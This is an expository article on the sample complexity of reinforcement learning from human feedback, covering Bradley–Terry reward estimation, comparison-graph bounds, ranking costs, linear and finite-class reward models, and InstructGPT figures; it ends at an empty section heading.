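# How many human comparisons reinforcement learning from human feedback needs

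## What is counted when a model learns from comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's judgements of which of two responses is better. It suits goals that nobody knows how to write as a formula, such as a helpful answer or a faithful summary. Researchers first tried it on simulated robots and Atari games, then on language models that summarise text and follow instructions, and it became widely known through ChatGPT. Today it is one stage of post-training, the work developers do on a language model after it has learned to predict text. The number of judgements RLHF needs matters because each one costs about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, latest version November 2026).

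Learning theory has two kinds of theorem about how much data a task requires. An upper bound shows that some procedure reaches a given quality with a certain amount of data, and a lower bound shows that no procedure can reach it with less than some amount. Both depend on what the theorist counts, and papers on RLHF use "complexity" for at least four different quantities. Telling these apart requires some knowledge of how RLHF works.

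### From a prompt to a trained policy

RLHF starts from a language model that can already follow instructions, usually because its developers have fine-tuned it on answers written by people. This is the base model, or reference policy. (Engineers often reserve "base model" for the earlier network that has only learned to predict text, but the distinction doesn't matter in the theory.) A policy is the model viewed as a rule that assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$. The base model's policy is $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$.

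Developers draw a prompt from a collection, have the model generate two responses, and ask a person which is better. Each judgment is one comparison. They ask for comparisons because people often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians.

A verdict is a single bit, and a noisy one. To get a score out of it, nearly all of the theory assumes the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each response has a hidden true reward $r^*(x,y)$, and the chance that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the difference:

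$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function. When two responses have the same reward, each is equally likely to be preferred. When their rewards differ by 1, the higher-reward response has a 73% chance of being preferred, and when they differ by 3, the chance is 95%. The model rests on the strong assumptions that all responses to a prompt can be placed on one scale and, as Liu and colleagues note, that every labeller shares that scale.

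The next step is to recover the rewards from the verdicts. The standard method is maximum likelihood: among the candidate reward functions, pick the one that makes the observed verdicts most probable. Write $y^w_i$ for the winner of the $i$-th comparison and $y^l_i$ for the loser. With $n$ comparisons the estimate is

$$\hat r = \arg\max_{r} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y^w_i) - r(x_i,y^l_i)\big).$$

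If the first response in a pair wins 330 of 600 comparisons, the most likely reward gap between the two is $\log(330/270)$, or about 0.2. For a language model, $r$ is a neural network, usually a copy of the language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. The same parameters score every response to every prompt.

Comparisons can show only differences in reward. Adding 5 to the reward of every response to one prompt doesn't change any win probability. This limitation is harmless because the shift doesn't change the best policy either.

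Last, the developers train the policy to earn a high estimated reward. Left to itself, this step tends to go wrong: the policy wanders off to odd responses that the reward model overrates, since nobody ever compared anything like them. The usual remedy is a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from the base model:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

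KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log \pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over responses drawn from $\pi$. It is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. The number $\beta$ sets the weight of the KL penalty.

This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

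Dividing the objective by $-\beta$ turns the problem into a minimisation. For each prompt, the quantity to minimise is then the average, under $\pi$, of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \hat r/\beta$. By the definition of $\pi_\beta$, this equals $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta) - \log Z(x)$. Since $Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, the minimum occurs where the divergence is zero, which happens only when $\pi = \pi_\beta$.

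The best policy shifts the base model's probability towards responses with higher reward. Suppose the base model gives two responses 50% each and their rewards differ by 0.2. The probability of the better response rises to 55% with $\beta = 1$, to 88% with $\beta = 0.1$, and to more than 99.99% with $\beta = 0.02$. A response to which the base model gives probability zero stays at zero, however high its reward.

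Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a real language model, because the sum runs over every possible response. Developers therefore approximate the solution with reinforcement learning. In each round, the current policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy's parameters slightly to raise the scores.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) solves the same formula for the reward, which gives $\beta \log(\pi_\beta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta\log Z(x)$. The term $Z(x)$ is intractable, but it cancels in the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) therefore replaces the reward in the likelihood with $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ and fits the language model directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward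 model or reinforcement learning.

### Four costs under one name

Each stage of this procedure uses up something different. The counts below follow from the settings for InstructGPT, the instruction-following model that OpenAI made from GPT-3, which are among the best documented. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had labellers rank between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of four responses contains 6 pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36.

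| Cost | What adds one to the count | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Human comparisons | One verdict on one pair | 198,000 to 1.19 million, before dropping ties |
| Prompts | One new prompt | 33,000 for the reward model, 31,000 for training the policy |
| Generated responses | One output sampled from a model | 132,000 to 297,000 for ranking, 256,000 while training the policy |
| Gradient steps | One update of the policy's parameters | About 4,000 |

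The last figure comes from 256,000 responses in batches of 512, with each batch split into eight updates. Query complexity is the number of human comparisons needed to reach a stated accuracy, and iteration complexity is the number of policy updates needed. Sample complexity is the amount of data needed, but depending on the paper, the data may be comparisons, prompts, demonstrations or generated responses.

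"One comparison" is not a clear unit of data, because many comparisons can come from a single ranking. A labeller who ranks nine answers adds 36 comparisons to the dataset, but they are not independent, because a ranking that puts A above B and B above C also puts A above C. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. They got better results by keeping all the pairs from one prompt together. A theorem about $n$ independent comparisons therefore does not apply directly to 1.19 million of these, and a cautious value for $n$ is closer to 33,000, which counts each ranking once.

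The number of human comparisons can be orders of magnitude smaller than the number of trials the agent learns from, which is the reason for using a reward model. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), an early demonstration on games and simulated robots, reported that learning a separate reward model cut the human interaction needed by a factor of roughly a thousand. The agent still went through a very large number of trials, but the reward model scored them and people saw only a small fraction.

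Theorists have since built the separation into their algorithms. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) places an interface between an ordinary reinforcement learner and the human. The interface keeps a list of all reward functions consistent with the human comparisons so far. When the learner needs a score for some behaviour, the interface supplies one without asking anyone if the listed functions roughly agree. If they disagree, a person compares that behaviour with a fixed reference. The number of human queries therefore does not grow with the number of samples the learner uses.

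*Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reaches a similar split by ordering the work differently. Its algorithm first collects trajectories (complete runs of behaviour) without reference to any reward, and collects human feedback afterwards. The number of human queries in its theorem depends on the complexity of the reward function but not on how the environment behaves. A single algorithm can thus have quite different bounds on human queries and environment steps. *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a review, gives both bounds for one method, and the leading term for environment steps is larger by a factor of the episode length.

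How much the number of human comparisons matters depends on prices. In the 2017 experiments, computing already cost about as much as non-expert labels, so reducing the number of labels further brought little benefit. Lambert puts the cost of a comparison by an AI judge at under a cent, which is why many developers now use AI judges for much or all of this work. His rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels have little noise but more bias. Collecting more comparisons averages out noise but does not correct a judge's consistent errors.

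### How good, how surely, and when the labels arrive

A count means little without the accuracy it buys. The usual yardstick is suboptimality, written ε: how far a policy's expected true reward falls short of the best achievable. For policies that give one fixed response per prompt, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, define it as

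$$\mathrm{SubOpt}(\hat\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[r^*(x,\pi^*(x)) - r^*(x,\hat\pi(x))\big],$$

where $\pi^*$ picks the response with the highest true reward. Two features of this definition are easy to miss. It uses the true reward, though training only ever sees the estimate, so a bound has to connect the two. It is also an average over prompts. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a policy with ε = 0.01 may be as bad as possible on one prompt in a hundred and perfect on the rest.

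Because the verdicts are random, any finite set of them can be misleading by chance. Theorems therefore include a failure probability δ. In a typical upper bound, $n$ comparisons suffice for the trained policy to have suboptimality at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

The bounds also depend on when the comparisons arrive. Offline data are fixed in advance, as in the work of Zhu and colleagues and in the original form of DPO. What the learner can achieve then depends on data coverage, which is how well the compared pairs inform it about the responses a good policy would give. Online data arrive during training, and the learner can choose what to ask next. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) analyses the purest version, in which the learner uses all earlier verdicts to pick each pair. Results of this kind often bound regret, the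 total reward lost during learning, instead of the quality of the final policy.

Practice mostly falls in between. Lambert describes contracts under which a labelling company delivers comparisons in weekly batches over about six weeks, with a chance to adjust between batches. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) analyses an algorithm that also collects comparisons in batches, partly because people can answer a whole batch in parallel.

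The term "online" can be confusing. Engineers apply it to the reinforcement learning stage because that stage always generates new responses, even when every human judgment is months old. InstructGPT's policy, for example, produced 256,000 new responses during training, but the reward model scored them, and most of the human comparisons were of responses from earlier, supervised models. If only human comparisons are counted, InstructGPT is close to an offline method.

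### One pair, and then all of them

The smallest possible case, with one prompt and two responses, shows how these quantities are related. If the responses' true rewards differ by 0.2, the better one wins 55% of comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model. How many verdicts does it take to identify the better response?

Hoeffding's inequality gives an answer. For $n$ independent votes, the chance that the observed win rate falls below the true one by $t$ or more is at most $e^{-2nt^2}$. The majority gets it wrong only if the observed rate drops from 55% to 50% or lower, so $t = 0.05$, and

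$$e^{-2n(0.05)^2} \le 0.05 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\log 20}{0.005} \approx 600.$$

About 600 comparisons of this one pair suffice to tell which side of 50% the win rate lies on, with an error probability of 5%. At a dollar per comparison, that costs 600 dollars. If an exact tie is also possible, the learner has to distinguish a win rate of 55% from one of 50%, and the natural cut-off is 52.5%. This halves $t$ and raises the number of comparisons to about 2,400.

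Hoeffding's inequality gives a cautious estimate of about 600 votes for the majority question, whereas the normal approximation gives about 270. The way the number scales is more informative than its exact size. Halving the reward gap from 0.2 to 0.1 quadruples the Hoeffding requirement to about 2,400, because the bound is proportional to $1/t^2$. With the gap kept at 0.2, lowering the error probability from 5% to 1% raises the requirement only from about 600 to about 920. Most of the bounds in this literature scale the same way, with a factor of $1/\varepsilon^2$ for precision and a factor of $\log(1/\delta)$ for error probability.

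Whether the 600 comparisons are needed depends on ε. A policy that has learned nothing and gives each response half the time falls only 0.1 short of the best policy, so a developer who accepts that shortfall needs no comparisons.

A reward gap of 0.2 is also very small by the standards of real data. Two labellers voting independently would agree 50.5% of the time, whereas Ouyang and colleagues found that their labellers agreed about 73% of the time. If every pair had the same gap, 73% agreement would correspond to a gap of about 1.6 and a win rate of 84%, and 14 comparisons would be enough. Real data mixes easy and hard pairs, so neither 14 nor 600 is typical.

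Either number is affordable for one pair. The trouble is the number of responses. A language model builds its output from tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens is an ordinary size. A response of 100 tokens, a short paragraph, involves 100 choices from that vocabulary. The number of possible responses to a single prompt is therefore

$$50{,}000^{100} \approx 10^{470}.$$

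Almost all possible responses are gibberish, but a learner that treats each response as a separate unknown can't rule one out without a comparison that includes it. There are too many responses for any budget to cover even one comparison for each.

Yet the method worked for InstructGPT, whose labellers ranked fewer than 300,000 responses. On prompts from customers whose data had played no part in training, labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to GPT-3's 85% of the time. Either the labellers' judgements generalised to responses that nobody had compared, or the base model had already ruled out all but a tiny fraction of the 10^470 possible responses, or both. It is also unclear whether the number of comparisons needed depends on the number of prompts, the number of states in tasks where one decision leads to the next, or the number of acceptable responses to a prompt,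 which can be in the thousands. Which of these counts enter the bounds, and under what conditions do the others drop out?

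## Comparing every response separately

In the tabular setting, every response to every prompt has its own unknown reward, and evidence about one reward gives no information about the others. Most of the theory of ranking from comparisons assumes this, as Zhu and colleagues note. The setting describes neural networks poorly, but it is the one where the numbers of prompts and responses determine how many comparisons are needed. Below, $m$ is the number of responses to one prompt, and $n$ is still the number of comparisons.

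### One prompt as a graph

Take a single prompt with $m$ responses. Draw each response as a node, and join two nodes with an edge if anyone has compared them. The result is the comparison graph. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2016), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, encode it in a matrix, the graph Laplacian:

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i x_i^\top .$$

The vector $x_i$ has a 1 for the first response in the $i$-th comparison, a −1 for the second and zeros elsewhere. If half the comparisons are of A with B and the other half of B with C, then

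$$L=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&-0.5&0\\-0.5&1&-0.5\\0&-0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each diagonal entry of $L$ is the share of comparisons that include that response, and each off-diagonal entry is minus the share that are between that pair of responses. For any list of rewards $v$, $v^\top L v$ is the average squared difference in reward between the two responses in a comparison. It measures how easily labellers can see the differences in reward.

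If people compare A only with B, and C only with D, a million times each, the labels give very precise estimates of the reward gap within each pair. But adding 5 to the rewards of both A and B changes none of the win probabilities, so the data fit equally well whether A and B are far better than C and D or far worse. In matrix terms, $v = (5,5,0,0)$ gives $v^\top L v = 0$. A few comparisons of B with C would help where another million labels on the same two pairs would not.

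This failure can be easy to miss. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) is a critique of Chatbot Arena, a public site that ranks chatbots by fitting the Bradley–Terry model to users' votes. It simulates 2,000 votes between seven chatbots of known skill. When any two chatbots could be paired, the fitted ranking matched the true one. When the simulation restricted the pairings so that the graph was disconnected, the software still returned a full ranking, but it misplaced the four weakest chatbots. Even a connected graph doesn't guarantee that the maximum likelihood estimate exists. For every way of dividing the items into two groups, each group must also have won at least once against the other. Otherwise, moving the two groups' scores further apart can always improve the fit.

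In a connected graph, score gaps add up along a path. If A scores 0.4 above B and B scores 0.3 above C, then A scores 0.7 above C, even if nobody has compared A with C. This assumes that each item has a single score. According to *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026), that assumption fails for near-copies of the same chatbot.

### A chain, a star and a complete graph

Shah and colleagues' main theorem concerns the minimax error, which is the error of the best possible estimator when the true rewards are the hardest ones for it. They fix the pairs in advance, assume that rewards lie between $-B$ and $B$, and shift them to sum to zero. The maximum likelihood estimate then has an expected total squared error, over all $m$ responses, of at most

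$$C\,\frac{m}{\lambda_2(L)\,n}.$$

Here $\lambda_2(L)$ is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the Laplacian. It is the smallest value that $v^\top L v$ can take when the rewards sum to zero and their squares sum to one, so it measures how well the comparisons detect the pattern of rewards they detect worst. It is zero exactly when the graph is disconnected. The constant $C$ depends on $B$, and some bound on the rewards is essential because a response that has won every comparison so far might be moderately or enormously better than its rivals.

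Once $n$ is large enough, no estimator on any graph can have a total squared error below a constant times $m^2/n$. A rough argument for this form is that each comparison involves two responses, so a response takes part in $2n/m$ comparisons on average, and the squared error of its estimated reward is proportional to $m/n$. Summing over $m$ responses gives $m^2/n$. The number of comparisons needed for a typical error of $\varepsilon$ per response is therefore proportional to $m/\varepsilon^2$, so it grows linearly with the number of responses.

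Whether a dataset achieves that rate depends on the shape of its graph. Three ways of spending 900 comparisons on ten responses show the difference:

- In a chain, people compare the first response with the second, the second with the third, and so on. There are nine edges with 100 comparisons each.
- In a star, they compare one central response with each of the others, which again gives nine edges with 100 comparisons each.
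- In a complete graph, they compare all 45 pairs, 20 times each.

For two responses of nearly equal quality, $k$ direct comparisons estimate the reward gap with a variance of about $4/k$, so an edge with 100 comparisons has a standard error of 0.2. Variances add along a path. In the chain, the first and last responses are nine edges apart, so the estimate of their gap has a standard error of 0.6. In the star, any two outer responses are two edges apart, and the standard error is 0.28.

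The complete graph has only 20 comparisons per pair, and those 20 alone would give a standard error of 0.45. But every pair is also linked by eight indirect routes through a third response and by longer routes, which together reduce the error to 0.2 for all 45 pairs.

*Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama, 2019) shows that if each edge is treated as a resistor, the uncertainty about the gap between two responses behaves like the electrical resistance between their nodes. It adds up along a chain of edges and falls when there are parallel routes.

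The next table gives the error rates that Shah and colleagues' theorem implies for $n$ comparisons spread evenly over the edges. The last two columns give the number of comparisons that bring the typical error per response down to 0.1, under the near-equal approximation.

| Graph | Total squared error | Comparisons for 10 responses | Comparisons for 100 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | $m^2/n$ | 1,600 | 20,000 |
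| Star | $m^2/n$ | 2,900 | 39,000 |
| Chain | between $m^3/n$ and $m^4/n$ | 5,900 | 660,000 |

The star needs about twice as many comparisons as the complete graph, however many responses there are. The chain needs under 4 times as many as the complete graph with ten responses, and the ratio keeps growing, reaching 34 with a hundred.

The chain's rate has a gap because the theorem's upper and lower bounds do not match for badly connected graphs. Shah and colleagues conjectured that the true rate is the sum of the reciprocals of the Laplacian's nonzero eigenvalues, divided by $n$, which is $m^3/n$ for the chain. Lee and Courtade's *Minimax Bounds for Generalized Pairwise Comparisons* proved one direction of the conjecture. *Minimax Rate for Learning From Pairwise Comparisons in the BTL Model* (2020), a second paper by Hendrickx and his co-authors, proved a rate of this kind in both directions,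 but for a different measure of error and with many comparisons on every edge. The correct rate for the chain is therefore very probably $m^3/n$.

A good graph does not have to include every pair, which would take 4,950 comparisons for 100 responses even if each pair were compared only once. Sparse graphs called expanders also achieve the $m^2/n$ rate. In these graphs, each response is compared with only a few others, but no large group is nearly cut off from the rest. Asking labellers to pick the best of a few responses or to give numerical scores changes only the constants in this rate.

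### Estimating, ranking and picking a winner

Many applications don't need an estimate of every reward. A developer might want only the order of the responses, or only the best one. The three goals require different numbers of comparisons, and finding the order can require the most.

Suppose that in every pair the better response wins with probability at least $\tfrac12+\Delta$. For a reward gap of 0.2, as in the two-response example earlier, Δ is 0.05. Hoeffding's inequality then settles one pair, with error probability $x$, after $\log(1/x)/(2\Delta^2)$ comparisons. A ranking of $m$ responses is right only if all $m-1$ neighbouring pairs are in the right order. To keep the total chance of a mistake below δ, each pair can have an error probability of only about $\delta/m$, so checking the whole ranking takes about

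$$\frac{m\,\log(m/\delta)}{2\Delta^2}$$

comparisons. The factor $m$ counts the neighbouring pairs, $1/\Delta^2$ is the price of noise, and the logarithm of $m$ is there because every pair has to be right at once. Papers on ranking write $n$ for the number of items, so this is the "$n \log n$ over the squared gap" of that literature. For ten responses with Δ = 0.05 and δ = 5%, it comes to about 9,300 comparisons.

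That is the number of comparisons needed to check a proposed order. Finding the order takes only a constant factor more if the learner can choose each pair based on earlier verdicts. *On Sample Complexity Upper and Lower Bounds for Exact Ranking* (Ren, Liu and Shroff, 2019) dates this result to 1994, and the same rate is a lower bound for the hardest cases.

Ren and colleagues extend the analysis to unequal gaps that the learner does not know in advance. Writing $\Delta_i$ for the smallest gap between response $i$ and any other, they prove, under mild conditions, a lower bound proportional to

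$$\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{1}{\Delta_i^2}\Big(\log\frac{m}{\delta}+\log\log\frac{1}{\Delta_i}\Big),$$

and their algorithm matches it for preferences that follow the Bradley–Terry model. Telling the learner that the model holds saves at most a constant factor.

An exact ranking is a poor target for RLHF because the closest pairs account for most of the comparisons in the sum. If two of the ten responses differ by only 0.02 in reward, ordering those two takes about 100,000 comparisons, more than ten times as many as the rest of the ranking. Yet a policy that picks the wrong one of the two loses only 0.02 in reward. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) likewise identifies the gap between responses and the connectivity of the comparisons as the two factors that govern how efficiently a learner can recover rewards.

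Finding the best response takes fewer comparisons than ranking them all, because most mistakes don't affect which response comes first. In a knockout tournament where each match is a majority vote over many comparisons, the best response only has to win its own matches, of which there are at most four when ten responses enter. Allowing a 1.25% chance of error in each match keeps the chance of eliminating the best response below 5%. With Δ = 0.05, each match then takes about 880 comparisons, and the nine matches take about 7,900.

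In larger tournaments, the organiser can halve the permitted error from one round to the next. Later rounds then need more comparisons per match but have far fewer matches, so the total number of comparisons stays close to $880\,m$, with no factor of $\log m$. With 1,000 responses, the tournament needs about 880,000 comparisons, while checking a full ranking needs nearly 2 million. No tabular method can remove the factor $m$, because a response that nobody has compared might be the best.

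### From one prompt to a thousand

Labellers compare responses to the same prompt, so the comparison graph for a whole dataset has no edges between prompts. It falls into one separate piece per prompt. The missing links do no harm, because a policy never has to choose between an answer to one question and an answer to another. But with nothing shared, each piece also needs its own comparisons, and the costs add up. Here are the figures for prompts with ten responses each:

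| Goal for each prompt | One prompt | 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate all rewards, with a typical error of 0.1 | 1,600 | 1.6 million |
| Find the best response, with 95% confidence | 7,900 | 7.9 million |
| Check a full ranking, with 95% confidence | 9,300 | 9.3 million |

The last two rows assume that the reward gap in every pair is at least 0.2. They also allow a 5% chance of error for each prompt separately, so about 50 of the 1,000 answers could be wrong. Wider gaps require far fewer comparisons. If the best response beat each of the others 84% of the time, the rate that matched the agreement between InstructGPT's labellers, a tournament would need about 170 comparisons per prompt, or 170,000 in all. InstructGPT's developers collected more than that, but they spread their comparisons over 33,000 prompts.

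Even a perfect result on the 1,000 prompts is worthless for prompt 1,001. Suppose each prompt's ten responses have rewards 0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on up to 1.8. On a new prompt a tabular learner can only guess, and a random guess falls short of the best response by 0.9 on average. If users mostly ask questions that were not in the training data, the suboptimality averaged over their prompts stays near 0.9, however many labels the developers buy for the old ones. (Tasks in which one decision leads to the next add a further count, the number of states.)

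The number of possible responses is a bigger problem than the number of prompts. On a complete graph, estimating the scores of $m$ responses with a typical error of ε takes about $2m/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons. For the $10^{470}$ possible short paragraphs counted earlier and ε = 0.1, that is $2\times10^{472}$ comparisons for one prompt, far more than anyone could collect. A million comparisons are enough, however, to estimate the scores of ten responses to each of about 600 prompts with a typical error of 0.1.

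### Choosing from a small pool

Treating responses as a short list is realistic when a system generates a few candidates and one person chooses among them. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) studies this case. For each question, its method, UserAlign, has the user compare pairs from a fixed pool of 20 texts or 40 images, then returns one item without retraining the model.

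They tested it with 960 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Some answered questions about food, such as what to cook for dinner, with 10 comparisons each, and others chose images, with 20. Half the participants followed their own taste, and half played a persona described to them. At the end, each participant compared the selected item with the model's default answer, which it gives with randomness turned off. The control method asked about random pairs.

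| Win rate against the default answer | Text, 5 comparisons | Text, 10 comparisons | Images, 10 comparisons | Images, 20 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UserAlign, own taste | 79.2% | 85.8% | 79.8% | 82.4% |
| Random pairs, own taste | 73.3% | 76.7% | 78.3% | 79.2% |
| UserAlign, persona | 82.5% | 89.2% | 81.7% | 90.0% |
| Random pairs, persona | 71.7% | 78.3% | 75.6% | 81.5% |

An item drawn at random from the pool won only 42% to 47% of the time, so a few questions made a large difference. The evidence that UserAlign's choice of pairs beats random pairs is less consistent. Each figure in the table comes from 120 sessions and has a standard error of about 3 or 4 percentage points. For people choosing images by their own taste, the difference between the two methods is no larger than that error. The win rates also measure only how often the chosen item beat the default, not whether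 it was the best in the pool.

Ten comparisons are very few compared with the tabular bounds. Even if a user never made a mistake, finding the best of 20 unrelated responses would take 19 comparisons, because every response but one has to lose at least once. If the user's verdicts were right 84% of the time, a tournament would need about 380 comparisons, which is too many to expect of a user when the average session lasted seven and a half minutes.

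Pădurean and colleagues get below these numbers by making two assumptions. The first is that the user's answers are consistent and free of noise, which they defend for short sessions about a single question. The second is that the user's reward for a response is a weighted sum of numbers taken from an existing neural network, 64 for each text and 512 for each image. One answer then rules out many possible weightings, and so changes the estimated rewards of responses the user has never seen.

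## Learning a reward function that generalises across responses

Most RLHF theory shares UserAlign's second assumption, that a reward is a weighted sum of known numbers. If the same weights score every response to every prompt, they are the only unknowns, and the bound on comparisons no longer depends on the number of prompts or responses.

### A weighted sum of known features

Let $\phi(x,y)$ be a list of $d$ numbers, or features, describing response $y$ to prompt $x$. For a language model, the usual choice is the output of the last hidden layer. Zhu and colleagues assume that the true reward is

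$$r^*(x,y) = \theta^{*\top}\phi(x,y),$$

where the learner knows $\phi$ but not the $d$ weights in $\theta^*$. The feature vectors have length at most $L$ and the weight vector has length at most $B$.

A comparison gives information only about the difference between two feature vectors. Write $u_i$ for that difference in the $i$-th comparison, and put all of them into one matrix:

$$\Sigma_D = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n u_i u_i^\top .$$

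If every response has a feature of its own, $\Sigma_D$ is the graph Laplacian from the tabular setting. When the comparisons cover every direction in feature space, the maximum likelihood estimate $\hat\theta$ satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_{\Sigma_D} \;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}}.$$

For any vector $v$, $\|v\|_{\Sigma_D}^2 = v^\top\Sigma_D v$ is the average of $(v^\top u_i)^2$ over the comparisons. The norm on the left-hand side is therefore the typical (root-mean-square) error in the predicted reward gap over the pairs that people compared.

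On the right, $C$ is a universal constant and $\gamma$ is the smallest slope of the logistic function over all reward gaps that the assumptions allow:

$$\gamma = \frac{1}{2+e^{-2LB}+e^{2LB}}.$$

(The exponents in the lemma contain $LB$ but should contain $2LB$, as in its proof.) The slope matters because when two responses are very unequal, the same one wins almost every time, so the verdicts contain little information about the size of the gap. The slope is 0.25 at a gap of 0 and 0.045 at a gap of 3, and a later section covers how this affects learning when the reward range is wide. If the comparisons don't cover some direction, the theorem still holds with $\Sigma_D+\lambda I$ in place of $\Sigma_D$ and an extra $\lambda B^2$ under the square root, for any $\lambda>0$.

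The proof has three steps. Let $\ell(\theta)$ be the average negative log-likelihood and $\Delta = \hat\theta-\theta^*$ the error.

1. The curvature of $\ell$ is an average of the matrices $u_iu_i^\top$, each multiplied by a slope of at least $\gamma$. So $\ell$ rises at least as fast as a parabola: $\ell(\theta^*+\Delta) \ge \ell(\theta^*) + \nabla\ell(\theta^*)^\top\Delta + \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\|\Delta\|^2_{\Sigma_D}$.
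2. The estimate minimises $\ell$, so $\ell(\hat\theta)\le\ell(\theta^*)$. Combining this with the first step and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\|\Delta\|_{\Sigma_D} \le \|\nabla\ell(\theta^*)\|_{\Sigma_D^{-1}}$.
3. At the true weights, the gradient is pure noise, an average of $n$ independent terms with mean zero. Each verdict has a variance of at most 1/4, so the expected square of the gradient's norm is at most $\tfrac{1}{4n}\cdot\tfrac1n\sum_i u_i^\top\Sigma_D^{-1}u_i$. The average of $u_i^\top\Sigma_D^{-1}u_i$ is exactly $d$, so this comes to $d/4n$. A concentration inequality adds the $\log(1/\delta)$.

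The number of responses drops out in the third step because the noise spreads over $d$ independent directions, however many responses those directions describe.

For pairs of nearly equal quality, the linear model's squared error is about $4d/n$, so reducing the typical error in the reward gap to 0.1 takes about $400d$ comparisons, or 40,000 with 100 features. A table of 1,000 prompts with ten responses each has nine unknown gaps per prompt, or 9,000 in total, and needs 3.6 million comparisons to reach the same accuracy. (The 1.6 million in the previous section allowed an error of 0.1 in each reward, and a gap combines two such errors.) With a million prompts, the table needs 3.6 billion comparisons, while the linear model still needs 40,000.

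### A list of candidate reward functions

Rewards need not be linear for this to work. Suppose the learner has a finite reward class $\mathcal R$, a list of candidate functions that includes the true one. Maximum likelihood then works by elimination. Take a wrong candidate whose predicted gaps are typically off by ε. For pairs of nearly equal quality, a standard argument shows that it fits $n$ verdicts as well as the truth does with probability at most about $e^{-n\varepsilon^2/32}$. Adding up this probability over the whole list gives

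$$|\mathcal R|\,e^{-n\varepsilon^2/32}\le\delta \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{32\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

The number of comparisons needed now depends on the logarithm of the number of candidates instead of on $d$. At ε = 0.1 and δ = 5%, it takes about 54,000 comparisons to choose among a million candidates and about 98,000 to choose among a trillion.

With the same 100 features and 16 possible values for each weight, the list has $16^{100}$ candidates. The natural logarithm of that number is 277, and the elimination argument requires about 900,000 comparisons, 22 times the 40,000 from the linear calculation. A factor of 8 comes from the more conservative proof, and most of the rest is the logarithm of 16, which is 2.8. Neither bound depends on the number of prompts.

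*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) extends the argument to infinite classes of reward functions. It replaces $|\mathcal R|$ with the bracketing number, the number of thin bands needed to enclose every candidate's predicted win probabilities. For linear rewards, the logarithm of this number is at most of order $d\log(BL/\varepsilon)$, so the argument recovers the linear bound with an extra logarithmic factor.

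Neither version explains much if $\mathcal R$ contains every setting of a large network's parameters. InstructGPT's reward model had 6 billion parameters. At 16 bits each, the logarithm of the number of settings is about 66 billion, and by the elimination argument it would take about two trillion comparisons to get the typical error down to 1. In practice, 33,000 rankings were enough for InstructGPT. For this kind of theory to explain that, the pretrained network must already supply features of which only a modest number matter. That is plausible, but the theorems assume that pretraining has done this and don't explain why it would.

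### Errors on pairs that nobody compared

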